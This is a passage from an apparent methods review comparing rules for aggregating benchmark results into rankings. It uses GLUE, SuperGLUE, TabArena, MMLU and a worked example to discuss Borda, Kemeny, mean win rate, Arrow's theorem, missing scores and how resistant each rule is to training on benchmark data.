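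On GLUE, the human baseline and the top system each have two first places, so they are tied under Plurality. Closely related systems can also distort this count, because many systems on these leaderboards are versions of the same few models and may split first places among themselves, while the human baseline has no close relative to split them with.

Vote splitting can't explain the Copeland result on SuperGLUE, however. The human baseline wins more tasks than it loses against 20 of its 21 competitors and ties with the other, ERNIE. But low scores on the remaining tasks bring the human mean down to 89.8, and ERNIE leads by that measure with 90.6. Whether machines appear to have overtaken people therefore depends on the aggregation rule, and it would be more informative to list the tasks on which each is ahead.

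Plurality and Minimax, two of the eight rules, are less suited to producing a full ranking. Both produce many ties on GLUE, where Plurality leaves 28 of the 30 entries tied with at least one other, 24 of them with a score of zero. The Threshold rule, which favours the system that comes last least often, gives two other winners, StructBERT+CLEVER on GLUE and T5+UDG on SuperGLUE.

Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between whole rankings, including a Kendall's tau of only 0.24 between mean score and Borda on SuperGLUE. This can't be right if their other results are. The two rules put the same six systems in the same order at the top and the same seven systems at the bottom. Only pairs within the middle nine or within the bottom seven can then be in opposite order, which is at most 57 of 231 pairs. Tau must be at least

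$$1 - \frac{2 \times 57}{231} \approx 0.51$$

Colombo and colleagues found a much more plausible correlation of 0.91 for the same two rules on a slightly longer version of the leaderboard. Individual systems' ranks are more reliable evidence than these correlations.

Another of their experiments measures how much the order of two systems depends on which other systems are ranked with them. It starts with two random systems, adds the others one at a time, and counts how often the order of the first two changes. On GLUE, this happened about eight times per run under Borda, nine under Dowdall and three under Copeland, and never under the mean. The test is harsher than adding one model to an established leaderboard, because the early additions join a very short list.

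### Language-model leaderboards since 2025

More recent work has compared rules on much larger score tables. Gordienko and colleagues used the scores of 22 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks on which it would need a perfect score to reach first place if the other models' scores stayed fixed. The table gives the median of this number over all models.

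| Benchmark | Mean score | Median score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, a typical model needs perfect scores on half of the tasks to reach first place. No model can need more, because a model with the top score on half of the tasks at least ties every competitor. Mean win rate requires far more tasks, since low ranks on the remaining ones still count against the model. First place in the same table is therefore much harder to change under mean win rate than under pairwise majority. Real improvements would have to cover more tasks than in the experiment, which gives the model perfect scores on the chosen tasks.

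On both tables, one model beats every other by pairwise majority, so no cycle affects first place. *Beyond Arrow* found cycles in most MMLU subjects, but it used performance metrics as the voters rather than the subjects themselves.

*MTEB* has a multilingual version, *MMTEB* (2025), which reports mean scores alongside its Borda ranking. In *MTEB-BR* (2026), a similar benchmark for Portuguese, the same model ranks first under both rules. In *FinTrace* (2026), which aggregates measures of how well models use financial tools, the same three models lead under the mean and the median.

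### The changes side by side

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Change at the top | Change in the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival prediction (Nießl and colleagues) | Mean, median, average rank, first places | Eight winners over 288 combinations, but at most four per score table without ties | Usually smaller than from changing the measure or datasets; largest single move from mean to median |
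| ICON challenge (Kotthoff) | Mean and aggregated ranks | None | Tau 0.89 |
| ICON challenge (Kotthoff) | Mean and median | ASAP_RF replaces zilla | Tau 0.71 |
| Medical segmentation (Maier-Hein and colleagues) | Mean and median; averaging before or after ranking | Varies by task | Almost every team moves in some tasks |
| GLUE (Colombo and colleagues) | Mean and Borda | None | Tau 0.92 |
| SuperGLUE (Colombo and colleagues) | Mean and Borda | None | Tau 0.91 |
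| XTREME (Colombo and colleagues) | Mean and Borda | Same winner; PolyGlot falls from third to sixth | Tau 0.82 |
| GLUE (Rofin and colleagues) | Mean and five voting rules | Same leader; human baseline rises from 15th to as high as second | Many ties under Plurality and Minimax |
| SuperGLUE (Rofin and colleagues) | Mean and five voting rules | Human baseline replaces ERNIE under three rules and ties with it under a fourth | First six places unchanged under Borda |

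## When the choice of rule changes the result

If one method scores higher than another on every dataset, mean score, average rank, median rank and the Kemeny ranking all put it ahead. In the worked example, B beats E and E beats F on all five datasets, and all four rules rank the three in that order, although they agree on little else. So these rules can disagree only about pairs of methods whose order changes between datasets. For those pairs, the result depends on how close the two methods are and on how badly each does where it loses.

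### Two benchmarks with fairly stable rankings

*FinTrace* scores 13 language models on nine measures of how well they use financial tools, such as choosing the right tool, avoiding repeated calls and answering correctly. The overall score is the mean of the nine, so it combines measures rather than datasets. *FinTrace* also ranks the models after leaving out one measure at a time, giving equal weight to four groups of measures, or taking the median instead of the mean. Each alternative ranking had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.974 with the published one, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. The top three models stayed the same.

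All of these alternatives still combine scores, but we can use the published results to test ranks as well. Ordering the models by average rank over the nine measures leaves the first eight in place and reverses only places 9 to 11, where the overall scores are within 0.03 of each other. The top of the ranking is stable because the measures mostly put those models in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6, in first place, scores at least as high as second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine measures.

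Even this ranking depends on the rule. Ranking the models by number of first places would put Qwen-3.5-9B second, although it comes last overall. It has the best score on both efficiency measures, apparently because it makes so few tool calls that it has little chance to waste or repeat one.

In *UnityBench-Mini3D*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 AI agents on 77 tasks in Unity, a program for building video games. Each agent is a language model combined with the software that lets it edit files and run tools. An agent's score on a task is the share of automatic tests that its result passes, and its overall score is the mean of its task scores. The tasks fall into seven skill categories of 3 to 19 tasks each. The top seven agents stay in the same order if every category counts equally instead of every task.

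A change of weights is a mild test, however. The top five agents are within two points of each other, and they are good at different things. If we rank only these five within each category and treat the categories as voters, three different agents can come first:

| Agent's model | Overall score | Average rank | Median rank | Place in Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | **72.5** | **2.79** | 3 | 3 |
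| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8 | 2.86 | 3 | **1** |
| Grok 4.5 | 71.2 | 2.86 | **2** | 2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.6 | 3.21 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.5 | 3.29 | 4 | 5 |

Grok 4.5 has the best median rank because it ranks first among the five agents in three categories and second in another, even though it is last in the other three. Each agent made only one attempt at each task, so gaps this small may not mean much under any rule.

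### Steady and all-or-nothing models on TabArena

The live TabArena leaderboard shows Elo, average rank, harmonic mean rank, improvability, and the score rescaled between the median and the best model. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures for 27 models on 51 datasets. Elo, average rank and win rate gave nearly identical orders, as they should when every model has a score on every dataset. The other measures also correlated strongly with these three. The correlations cover only models that were in the top ten on at least one of four measures, so the agreement isn't just due to weak models doing badly on everything.

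Measures can agree about the existing models and still reward different things. To find out what each measure rewards, Tschalzev and colleagues added invented models to the leaderboard. A steady model, which had the same position on every dataset, came first by both Elo and average rank when that position was sixth. An all-or-nothing model, which came either first or last on each dataset, missed the top ten on four of the five measures even when it was first on more than half of the datasets. It made the top ten only on harmonic mean rank.

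The arithmetic for average rank is simple. If a model is first among *n* models on a share *p* of the datasets and last on the rest, its average rank is

$$\bar{r} = p + n(1-p)$$

With 28 models, including the invented one, and *p* = 0.6, the all-or-nothing model's average rank is 11.8. It would have to come first on 42 of the 51 datasets to match the steady model's average rank of 6.

Median rank and the Kemeny ranking would both put the all-or-nothing model first if it won on more than half of the datasets, because its median rank would be 1 and it would be a Condorcet winner.

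| Measure | Steady model (always sixth) | All-or-nothing model (first on 60%, last on 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | **6.0** | 11.8 |
| Median rank | 6 | **1** |
| Harmonic mean rank | 6.0 | **1.6** |
| Datasets won against the other model | 40% | **60%** |

Median rank and Kemeny would still put the all-or-nothing model first, whether it was slightly worse than the others on the remaining datasets or completely useless on them.

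Real models show milder versions of both patterns. Tschalzev and colleagues identified them by using repeated train-and-test splits to check which differences on each dataset were statistically significant. RealMLP, which led TabArena when it launched, matched the best performance on only two datasets and was never the only model to do so, but it avoided poor results. CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA were each unmatched on some datasets but did badly on many others.

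Of the paper's new measures, the number of datasets on which a model did significantly worse than the median model was most closely aligned with the leaderboard. The number on which no other model matched it was least aligned. This supports the view that the usual measures mainly reward avoiding failure. The second measure has a weakness, though, because adding a near-copy of a model can reduce that model's count to zero.

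### How much a failure costs

The original TabArena results from Erickson and colleagues show which places change on a real leaderboard. Elo and average rank put all 44 entries in the same order, but the other measures move some of them a long way:

| Entry | Elo and average rank | Rescaled score | Improvability | Harmonic mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (ensemble) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| TabM (ensemble) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
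| LightGBM (ensemble) | 3 | 4 | tied for 6 | tied for 7 |
| CatBoost (ensemble) | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| TabPFN v2 (ensemble) | 11 | 3 | tied for 6 | 1 |
| TabICL (default) | 14 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| TabDPT (default) | 21 | 17 | 20 | 4 |

RealMLP is slightly ahead of TabM on four of the five measures. Their Elo ratings are 1569 and 1552, each with a margin of error of about 25.

Much of TabPFN v2's change in position comes from its 18 filled-in results; TabICL has 15. Erickson and colleagues filled in these results with those of an untuned random forest, which they chose as a penalty that was weak but not unreasonably so.

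That penalty varies by measure. The random forest's average rank is 33.1, so each filled-in result enters the average as a rank of about 33. The penalty is much smaller under harmonic mean rank, and under the rescaled score the result usually counts as 0, no worse than a median result.

If TabPFN v2's 18 filled-in positions were all about 33rd, its average rank on the other 33 datasets must have been about 5, compared with 14.9 overall. When Erickson and colleagues looked at those 33 datasets separately, TabPFN v2 was well ahead of the other models. Whether it belongs in first or eleventh place therefore depends mostly on whether it can handle the reader's data.

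TabDPT had no filled-in results, so its rise from 21st to fourth must have a different cause. Of the entries in the table, it most resembles the all-or-nothing model. It won on seven datasets, more than any other entry except the TabPFN v2 ensemble, but its average rank was only 20.3.

### Ranking with missing scores

Scores can also be missing for reasons unrelated to quality. Large models can be expensive to run, some systems are private, and privacy rules keep some datasets in-house (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*). Researchers often respond by dropping the incomplete methods or tasks, which can bias the ranking.

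Himmi and colleagues instead consider every complete ranking compatible with the known results. If X beat Y on a dataset and Z has no score, there are three such rankings, with Z first, second or last. X is ahead of Z in two of them, so X gets two thirds of a win over Z, and Z gets one third. If two methods both lack a score, each gets half a win over the other. Adding up these shares over all datasets gives a Borda count.

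There is a simpler way to describe the result when each dataset gives one ranking. Suppose *k* of the *n* methods have scores on a dataset. A method in position *r* among those *k* gets its expected position in a complete ranking, and a missing method gets the middle position:

$$\text{scored: } \frac{r(n+1)}{k+1} \qquad \text{missing: } \frac{n+1}{2}$$

Suppose that C crashed on datasets 4 and 5 of the worked example, where it originally came last. The table shows the average ranks of the three leading methods under five ways of handling the two missing results.

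| Treatment of C's missing scores | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put C last | 2.80 | 2.40 | 3.40 | B |
| Average C's ranks over datasets 1 to 3 only | 2.80 | 2.40 | 1.67 | C |
| Use all compatible rankings | 3.10 | 2.47 | 2.40 | C |
| Drop datasets 4 and 5 for everyone | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | A and C |
| Drop C | 2.60 | 1.80 | – | B |

Under average rank, any of the three methods can come first or tie for first, depending on how we handle C's missing scores. The Kemeny ranking is more stable here: A comes first whether we rank C last on the two datasets where it has no score, ignore comparisons that involve the missing scores, drop those datasets, or drop C.

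Himmi and colleagues tested their approach on a collection of over 131 million scores. They report that it was more robust than existing methods and produced different rankings. Like a Kemeny ranking that ignores missing results, it works well when results are missing for reasons unrelated to performance, but it penalizes crashes too little. In the example, it places C in the middle on datasets 4 and 5, which is just enough to put C ahead of B.

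Filling gaps with the middle rank can also be too harsh. Among 28 methods, one that ran on only half the datasets and won on all of those would have an average rank of 7.75, behind a method that always came sixth among those with scores. Any method with many gaps ends up near the middle, so a leaderboard that fills gaps this way should also show how many results each method has.

### Arrow's theorem

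It would be convenient to have a rule without any of these problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, for rules that combine rankings, there isn't one. Suppose there are at least three methods and two datasets, and the rule must return a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the rankings on the datasets are. Then it can't have all three of these properties:

- If every dataset puts X above Y, the consensus ranking does too.
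- The order of X and Y depends only on how each dataset orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single dataset always decides the result.

Each of the ordinal rules lacks something on this list. Average rank, median rank and the Kemeny ranking violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, though the Kemeny ranking does so only when the majorities contain cycles or ties. Pairwise majority has all three properties but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Using only one dataset would avoid both problems, but the other datasets would then serve no purpose.

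The theorem does not apply to the mean score, because the mean uses more information than the rankings contain, but averaging requires scores to be comparable between datasets.

The theorem implies that any rule with the three properties must fail on some possible set of rankings, but a particular benchmark may never produce such a set.

### Single-peaked rankings

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in real results that prevent pairwise majority from producing cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, in which the methods can be arranged along a single line so that every dataset ranks one method highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side.

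One example compares three language models on the human ageing questions in MMLU, with accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. GPT-4-1106 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on brevity and GPT-3.5 on speed. The rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed in the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, because no metric ranks GPT-4-0613, the middle model, last. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the others by two votes to one.

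With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority voting always produces a winner. If the voters are sorted by where their favourite methods stand on the line, the winner is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer it to any method on its right, and together they form a majority. The same argument works for methods on its left. Preferences over the remaining methods are still single-peaked after the winner is removed, so repeating the step gives a full ranking without cycles.

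Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for the pairwise majorities to fit together into one ranking. In the worked example, they fit together even though the datasets are not single-peaked. Among A, B and D, dataset 1 puts D last, dataset 3 puts B last and dataset 5 puts A last. However the three are arranged along a line, one stands between the other two, and no single-peaked ranking can put that one last. Single-peakedness also doesn't make other rules agree with pairwise majority.

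HELM's rankings were single-peaked on all 57 MMLU subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings (41%). Each setting combines one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of metrics, and the metrics are treated as the voters. Four of the six metrics are slightly different ways of checking the same answers. When all the voters were these accuracy metrics, the rankings were single-peaked on all subjects in 411 of 415 settings, compared with 1,015 of 3,071 when speed or output length was included.

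Most of the model sets were also small, which makes the condition easier to meet. With three models and three metrics, even random rankings are single-peaked 78% of the time, while the real rankings on individual subjects were single-peaked 93% of the time. With nine models, the figure for real rankings fell to 23%, although random rankings would almost never be single-peaked. Tie-breaking also affected which settings passed. Reversing the alphabetical order used to break ties changed the total only from 1,426 to 1,342, but just 1,208 settings passed under both orders.

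The condition also became rarer as the number of voters grew. It held on all subjects in 53% of settings with three metrics but only 5% of those with six. Part of this drop occurred because the larger sets always included speed or length. Still, a benchmark with 50 varied datasets as voters seems unlikely to meet the condition exactly.

Single-peaked rankings were much rarer in two other collections of results. On PMLB, with six classifiers judged by accuracy and two kinds of robustness, the rankings were single-peaked on seven of 63 datasets. On OpenML, with seven classifiers judged by accuracy, training time and prediction time, they were single-peaked on none of 80, as one would expect, because accuracy and speed often favour different classifiers.

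Pairwise majority worked much more often than these figures suggest. It gave a complete ranking on 51 of the 63 PMLB datasets and 40 of the 80 OpenML datasets. There was a classifier that beat each of the others on 60 of the PMLB datasets and 61 of the OpenML datasets. Checking the majorities directly therefore makes more sense than relying on single-peakedness, especially if the aim is only to find a winner.

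## Choosing and reporting an aggregation rule

Every ordinal rule lacks at least one of the properties in Arrow's theorem, so benchmark authors have to decide which weaknesses matter for how people will use the ranking. The table lists six questions a reader might have, with the answers for the worked example.

| Question | Summary that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which method has the smallest expected loss? | Mean score | D |
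| Which method is never far behind the best? | Largest gap to the best score | D (4 points) |
| Which method is most likely to beat a randomly chosen competitor? | Average rank or mean win rate | B |
| Which method is most likely to come first on the next dataset? | Share of first places | A and B (2 of 5 each) |
| Which method beats each rival more often than not? | Pairwise majority | A |
| Which two methods are worth keeping if a user can try both? | Mean of the better score on each dataset | B and C |

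Someone who wants a safe default for an unknown dataset could reasonably ask either the second or the third question. If points mean the same thing on every dataset, D is the safer choice, because it is never more than 4 points behind the best method, while B is 22 points behind on dataset 3. If only ranks can be trusted, B is safer, because it never finishes below fourth, while D finishes fifth on dataset 4. The answer to the first question also depends on whether points mean the same thing on every dataset, and on whether the benchmark contains different kinds of data in roughly the proportions that the user will meet.

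The last question concerns a portfolio, a small set of methods from which the user picks one for each new dataset. B and C together reach a mean of 83.6 if the user always picks the better of the two, against 84.0 with all six methods available. C has the lowest mean score of all, and D, which has the highest, is not in the best pair. (The user needs some way to tell which method is better on a new dataset, such as a test on held-out data.)

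Tschalzev and colleagues make a similar distinction for tabular models. They consider averages suitable for choosing a robust default, but not for finding the models needed for peak performance on particular datasets. Nine of the 27 models they analysed on TabArena were unmatched on at least one dataset. Two of these, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5, look similar on the usual leaderboard measures but were unmatched on different datasets, so a portfolio may need both.

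### Estimating which method will win next

The share of first places ignores everything below first place. Painsky argues that second and third places also contain information about who will win on a future dataset, and proposes the estimate

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, c_{i,k}$$

where $c_{i,k}$ is the number of datasets on which method *i* came *k*-th. The weights $w_k$ are not negative and add up to 1. Putting all the weight on first place gives the share of wins. Whatever the weights, the estimates for all the methods add up to 1, because each position occurs once per dataset.

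There are two ways to set the weights. One fixes them in advance to limit the expected error in the worst case. If only first and second places count, this gives

$$w_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{2m+2}$$

which is 0.92 for five datasets and 0.996 for 121. Second places get so little weight because the worst case is a method that always comes second while the others share the wins. Painsky regards that case as unlikely in practice and the fixed weights as overly cautious.

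The other way learns the weights from the data:

1. Leave out one dataset and compute the estimates from the rest.
2. Take the probability that these estimates give to the method that won on the omitted dataset, and record its negative logarithm as the loss.
3. Repeat this for every dataset, and choose the weights with the smallest average loss.

Painsky normally uses only the first three positions and requires that a lower position never gets more weight than a higher one. In the worked example, this means choosing the weights that maximise

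$$2\log(w_1 + w_3) + \log(2w_2) + 2\log(w_1 + 2w_3)$$

The middle term comes from dataset 3. C wins there, finishes second on two other datasets, and is outside the top three on the rest. The best weights are 1/3 each, so the estimate is a method's share of all top-three places. B gets 27%, A and C 20% each, E and F 13% each, and D 7%.

This breaks the tie between A and B in B's favour. But it also gives F a 13% chance of winning the next dataset, even though B and E both beat F on all five datasets. The estimator counts positions but doesn't use head-to-head results, and five datasets are too few to learn sensible weights.

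In simulations with six methods, the learned weights came closer to the true win probabilities than win counts did, especially when the methods were about equally good. Painsky assigned probabilities to the 720 possible rankings at random, so a method's second places contained little information about its chance of winning. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from smoothing, because spreading the weight over several positions pulls the estimates closer together. With many datasets, the two approaches gave the same results.

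The tests on real benchmarks estimated the win probabilities from some of the datasets and measured the loss on the others (lower is better).

| Benchmark | Methods | Win counts | Learned weights | Borda count | p-value, win counts against learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla, the hardest datasets from McElfresh and colleagues | 19 | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 0.0075 |
| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, one software package only | 51 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 0.07 |
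| A comparison of deep learning with other methods by Shmuel and others | 20 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 0.01 |

The gains are small. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the actual winner rises from 15.6% to 16.9% on TabZilla, from 3.5% to 3.6% on the second benchmark, and from 8.6% to 8.9% on the third. The leader changes only on TabZilla, where CatBoost and XGBoost tie on wins. XGBoost has 16 second places to CatBoost's five, so the learned weights put it ahead, 27.8% to 24.5%.

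The comparison with the Borda count is hard to interpret. Borda points are not meant as probabilities. Also, Painsky reports different orders for the Borda count and average rank on two of the benchmarks, even though the two rules must give the same order on a complete table without ties.

The estimator assumes that each dataset's ranking is an independent draw from the same distribution, so it is of little use to someone who knows what kind of data they will have next. Results on similar datasets would be a better guide. Painsky also advises leaving out methods that are not serious contenders, because they add noise.

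### Scores, ranks and direct comparisons

People who prefer averaging scores argue that the size of a difference matters. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, describe a choice between two methods, one of which has a 90% chance of losing by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of winning by a lot. Many people would choose that method, but the other has a much better average rank. The usual reply is that the sizes of differences can't be compared across datasets that use different measures, which is why HELM started out with mean win rate.

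The objection to ranks is that they depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, argue that people who use ranks because they don't think scores can be compared between datasets can't avoid this. Without comparisons between datasets, they can only compare a method's score with other methods' scores on the same dataset. Jansen and colleagues therefore want to make the scores comparable first, and believe this is possible if researchers specify the task in enough detail. That seems realistic for datasets from one application, where someone can say how serious an error is, but much less so for a benchmark that mixes medical records with house prices.

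Pairwise majority does not require a common scale, and its comparison of two methods does not depend on the other methods in the benchmark. However, it may produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it did for the ICON challenge.

### Leaving some methods unranked

A partial order ranks some pairs of methods and leaves others unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that established benchmarking schemes usually aim for a single total order despite Arrow's theorem. Jansen and colleagues likewise want a comparison that can leave two methods unranked when the evidence is unclear.

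Their approach builds on stochastic dominance. With a single performance measure, method *i* dominates method *j* if it reaches every possible score threshold on at least as many datasets as *j*. To check this, sort each method's scores and compare them place by place:

| Method | Lowest | | Middle | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 74 | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 73 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
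| C | 50 | 60 | 79 | 89 | 95 |
| D | 66 | 77 | 82 | 87 | 94 |
| E | 69 | 72 | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| F | 68 | 71 | 75 | 83 | 85 |

B dominates E and E dominates F, so B also dominates F. No other pair is ordered. D nearly dominates B, scoring higher in four of the five columns, but its lowest score is 66 and B's is 70. Someone who cares mostly about the worst result could still prefer B.

The general version handles several performance measures at once. It considers every utility function *u*, meaning every way of assigning a value to a set of results, that respects two kinds of information. Results that are at least as good on every measure must get at least as high a value. Where the sizes of differences are meaningful, a larger improvement must also add at least as much value as a smaller one. Method *i* dominates *j* if its average value is at least as high under every such function:

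$$\min_{u} \sum_{q} u(q)\,\big(\pi_i(q) - \pi_j(q)\big) \ge 0$$

Here $\pi_i(q)$ is the share of datasets on which method *i* has the results *q*. Finding the minimum means solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly. Adding or removing other methods cannot change the answer for *i* and *j*, because the formula uses only the results of those two methods.

If there is only one measure and equal differences on it are equally valuable, the utility function must be a straight line. The rule then reduces to ranking by mean score, which gives the full ranking D, B, A, E, F, C again. How much a partial order leaves unranked therefore depends on how much its users assume.

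Jansen and colleagues tested the approach on seven simulated classifiers with two performance measures and 7 to 18 datasets. When used only to describe the sample, it recovered the true order about as well as a simple alternative, which places one classifier above another if it has the better average rank on both measures. The advantage appeared in significance testing, where their test recovered the order at least as well as rank-based tests that required a significant difference on both measures. The case for the method therefore rests more on the assumptions it avoids than on greater accuracy.

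A partial order can be unhelpful to a reader who has to choose one method. In the worked example, it shows only that E and F are not worth considering if B is available.

### The pairwise comparison matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a less radical alternative that still ranks the methods overall but emphasizes direct comparisons between them. Their Multiple Comparison Matrix has a row and a column for each method. Each cell contains the mean difference in score between the two methods, the number of datasets on which the row method wins, ties and loses, and the p-value of a Wilcoxon test. Adding or removing another method changes none of these numbers.

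The next table shows the matrix for the worked example, with only one cell for each pair and no p-values. Each cell gives the row method's mean lead in points, followed by its wins and losses.

| | B | A | E | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.4 (1–4) | 2.8 (2–3) | 3.8 (3–2) | 4.8 (3–2) | 6.6 (2–3) |
| B | | 0.4 (2–3) | 1.4 (5–0) | 2.4 (5–0) | 4.2 (2–3) |
| A | | | 1.0 (3–2) | 2.0 (3–2) | 3.8 (4–1) |
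| E | | | | 1.0 (5–0) | 2.8 (2–3) |
| F | | | | | 1.8 (2–3) |

In seven of the 15 cells, the method with the higher mean loses on more datasets than it wins. Readers can see that D's first place depends on the size of its wins. P-values would add nothing here, because with five datasets the two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625.

With more datasets, the mean difference, win counts and p-value in a cell can be informative together. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared classifiers for time series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, on 108 datasets. ROCKET's mean accuracy is 0.41 percentage points higher than InceptionTime's, with 58 wins and 43 losses, and the p-value is 0.15. H-InceptionTime's lead over InceptionTime is smaller, at 0.33 points, but more consistent, with 51 wins, 36 losses and 21 ties, and a p-value of 0.049.

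*Bake off redux* (2023), a review of such classifiers, adopted the matrix and found that direct comparisons and average rank sometimes disagree. For example, WEASEL 2.0 has more pairwise wins than RDST or QUANT, but a worse average rank than either when all eight classifiers are ranked together.

By design, the matrix does not correct for the number of tests. Benavoli and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon test with such a correction so that the verdict on two methods would not depend on the other methods in the comparison. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that the correction reintroduces this dependence. They took four classifiers and added every set of four others from a pool of 19. Across the 3,876 sets, they found four different patterns of significance among the original four classifiers, and the most common pattern appeared in fewer than half of the sets.

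Dropping the correction has a drawback too, because it allows more false positives. With 24 equally good methods, about 14 of the 276 pairs would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the p-value as a description of how consistent a difference is on this benchmark, and not to draw conclusions about new data from it. Many researchers will not follow this advice, because the software prints p-values below 0.05 in bold.

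The matrix also relies on an aggregation rule. By default it sorts the methods by mean score, which keeps the order of any two methods stable but requires scores on a common scale.

### Resistance to training on the benchmark

Public leaderboards give developers a reason to train on the benchmark's data. Gordienko and colleagues argue that resistance to this should be a central criterion in benchmark design. By their count, the median number of tasks a model needs to reach first place is much higher under mean win rate (44.5 of 57 on MMLU and 22 of 24 on BIG-Bench Hard) than under the mean (16 and 13). The table gives the share of BIG-Bench Hard models that could reach first place with only a few tasks.

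| Rule | At most 5 tasks | At most 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.98% | 19.3% |
| Median score | 1.04% | 15.5% |
| Pairwise majority | 0.33% | 6.2% |
| Mean win rate | 0.49% | 3.4% |

The calculation assumes that the model gets perfect scores on the chosen tasks, that its scores on all other tasks and its competitors' scores stay the same, and that each task requires the same resources. These assumptions favour the developer, because leaked data may help only partly and may harm performance on other tasks.

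In the worked example, F needs to train on only one dataset to come first by mean or median score. By average rank, training on two datasets ties it with B, and it needs three to lead alone. It also needs three under pairwise majority, because it has to beat B and E on most of the datasets.

The medians describe a typical model, but manipulating the benchmark is more likely to be worthwhile for a model near the top. On MMLU, the number of models that could be first with five subjects or fewer, including the one already first under each rule, was three of 22 under the mean and two under the median. Under pairwise majority and mean win rate, only the model already first qualified. On BIG-Bench Hard, fewer models could reach the top with five tasks under pairwise majority than under mean win rate, though the difference is within the uncertainty. Mean win rate is therefore clearly the hardest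 rule to manipulate in favor of an average model, but not necessarily a strong one.

The low figures for the mean also partly reflect how much room the models have to improve. Gordienko and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each figure by the number of tasks that would be needed if every task offered an average gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the typical ratio is 0.81 for the mean and 0.92 for mean win rate, so a developer who chooses the best tasks to train on needs about 19% fewer tasks under the mean and 8% fewer under mean win rate. This difference is much smaller than the one between the unadjusted counts of 13 and 22 tasks.

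They also prove that finding the optimal set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate. This hardness offers little protection, since they solved the problem exactly for all 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard with ordinary integer-programming software.

Mean win rate can still be manipulated in a different way, because a developer can raise a model's win rate by entering weaker variants of it. It makes the most sense where the organisers control who enters and the test data are public. Where anyone can submit any number of models, a rule that compares two methods without considering the others seems safer.

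### Fixing the rule and reporting the alternatives

The most important step is to choose the rule, and write down the reason, before seeing any results. In the survival benchmark, a few defensible changes were enough to bring most methods to or near their best possible rank, and Nießl and colleagues point out that readers cannot check when researchers made their choices. They suggest preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan in advance. Some journals go further and review the plan before the study begins. Another safeguard, borrowed from clinical trials, is to label the methods "Method A" and "Method B" and tell the analysts the real names only at the end.

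Authors should also publish their code and the complete score table, with missing results marked. Anyone can then apply a different rule, remove a method or look at only one kind of data. All the re-analyses of published benchmarks depended on such tables.

Reporting alternative analyses is common in applied research but rare in benchmark studies, according to Nießl and colleagues. The alternatives need to be rules that can produce different rankings. On a complete table, average rank, the Borda count, mean win rate and Elo count as one rule. A reasonable minimum is average rank, one score-based rule, and the table of pairwise wins with a note on whether any method beats all the others. The rule fixed in advance should still decide the headline result, or the extra rankings give researchers more results to choose from.

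To see how much the result depends on the particular datasets, authors can draw the same number of datasets at random with replacement, rank the methods again, and repeat this many times. They should draw related datasets as a group. Gordienko and colleagues did the same with models, resampling developers and keeping each developer's models together, since several versions of one model are not independent evidence.

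Nießl and colleagues want authors to state clearly that their results depend on the design and analysis they chose. Listing which conclusions hold under every aggregation rule and which do not is more informative than a general disclaimer.

### What such a report would contain for the worked example

Drawing five times with replacement from five datasets gives 3,125 equally likely ordered samples, few enough to enumerate in full. The table shows how often each method comes first across these samples, with ties split equally. It uses pairwise majority in place of the Kemeny ranking, and the last column for that rule counts the samples with no Condorcet winner.

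| Rule | A | B | C | D | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7% | 25% | 7% | **60%** | – |
| Average rank | 22% | **65%** | 13% | 0% | – |
| Median rank | 32% | 32% | **37%** | 0% | – |
| Pairwise majority | **49%** | 32% | 6% | 0% | 13% |

B's lead by average rank and D's lead by mean score are the most stable, but each disappears in more than a third of the samples. D never comes first by mean score in a sample without dataset 3. Three methods are about equally likely to come first by median rank.

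B ranks above E, and E above F, in every sample and under every rule. If mean accuracy had been chosen in advance, a fair summary of the benchmark could read as follows.

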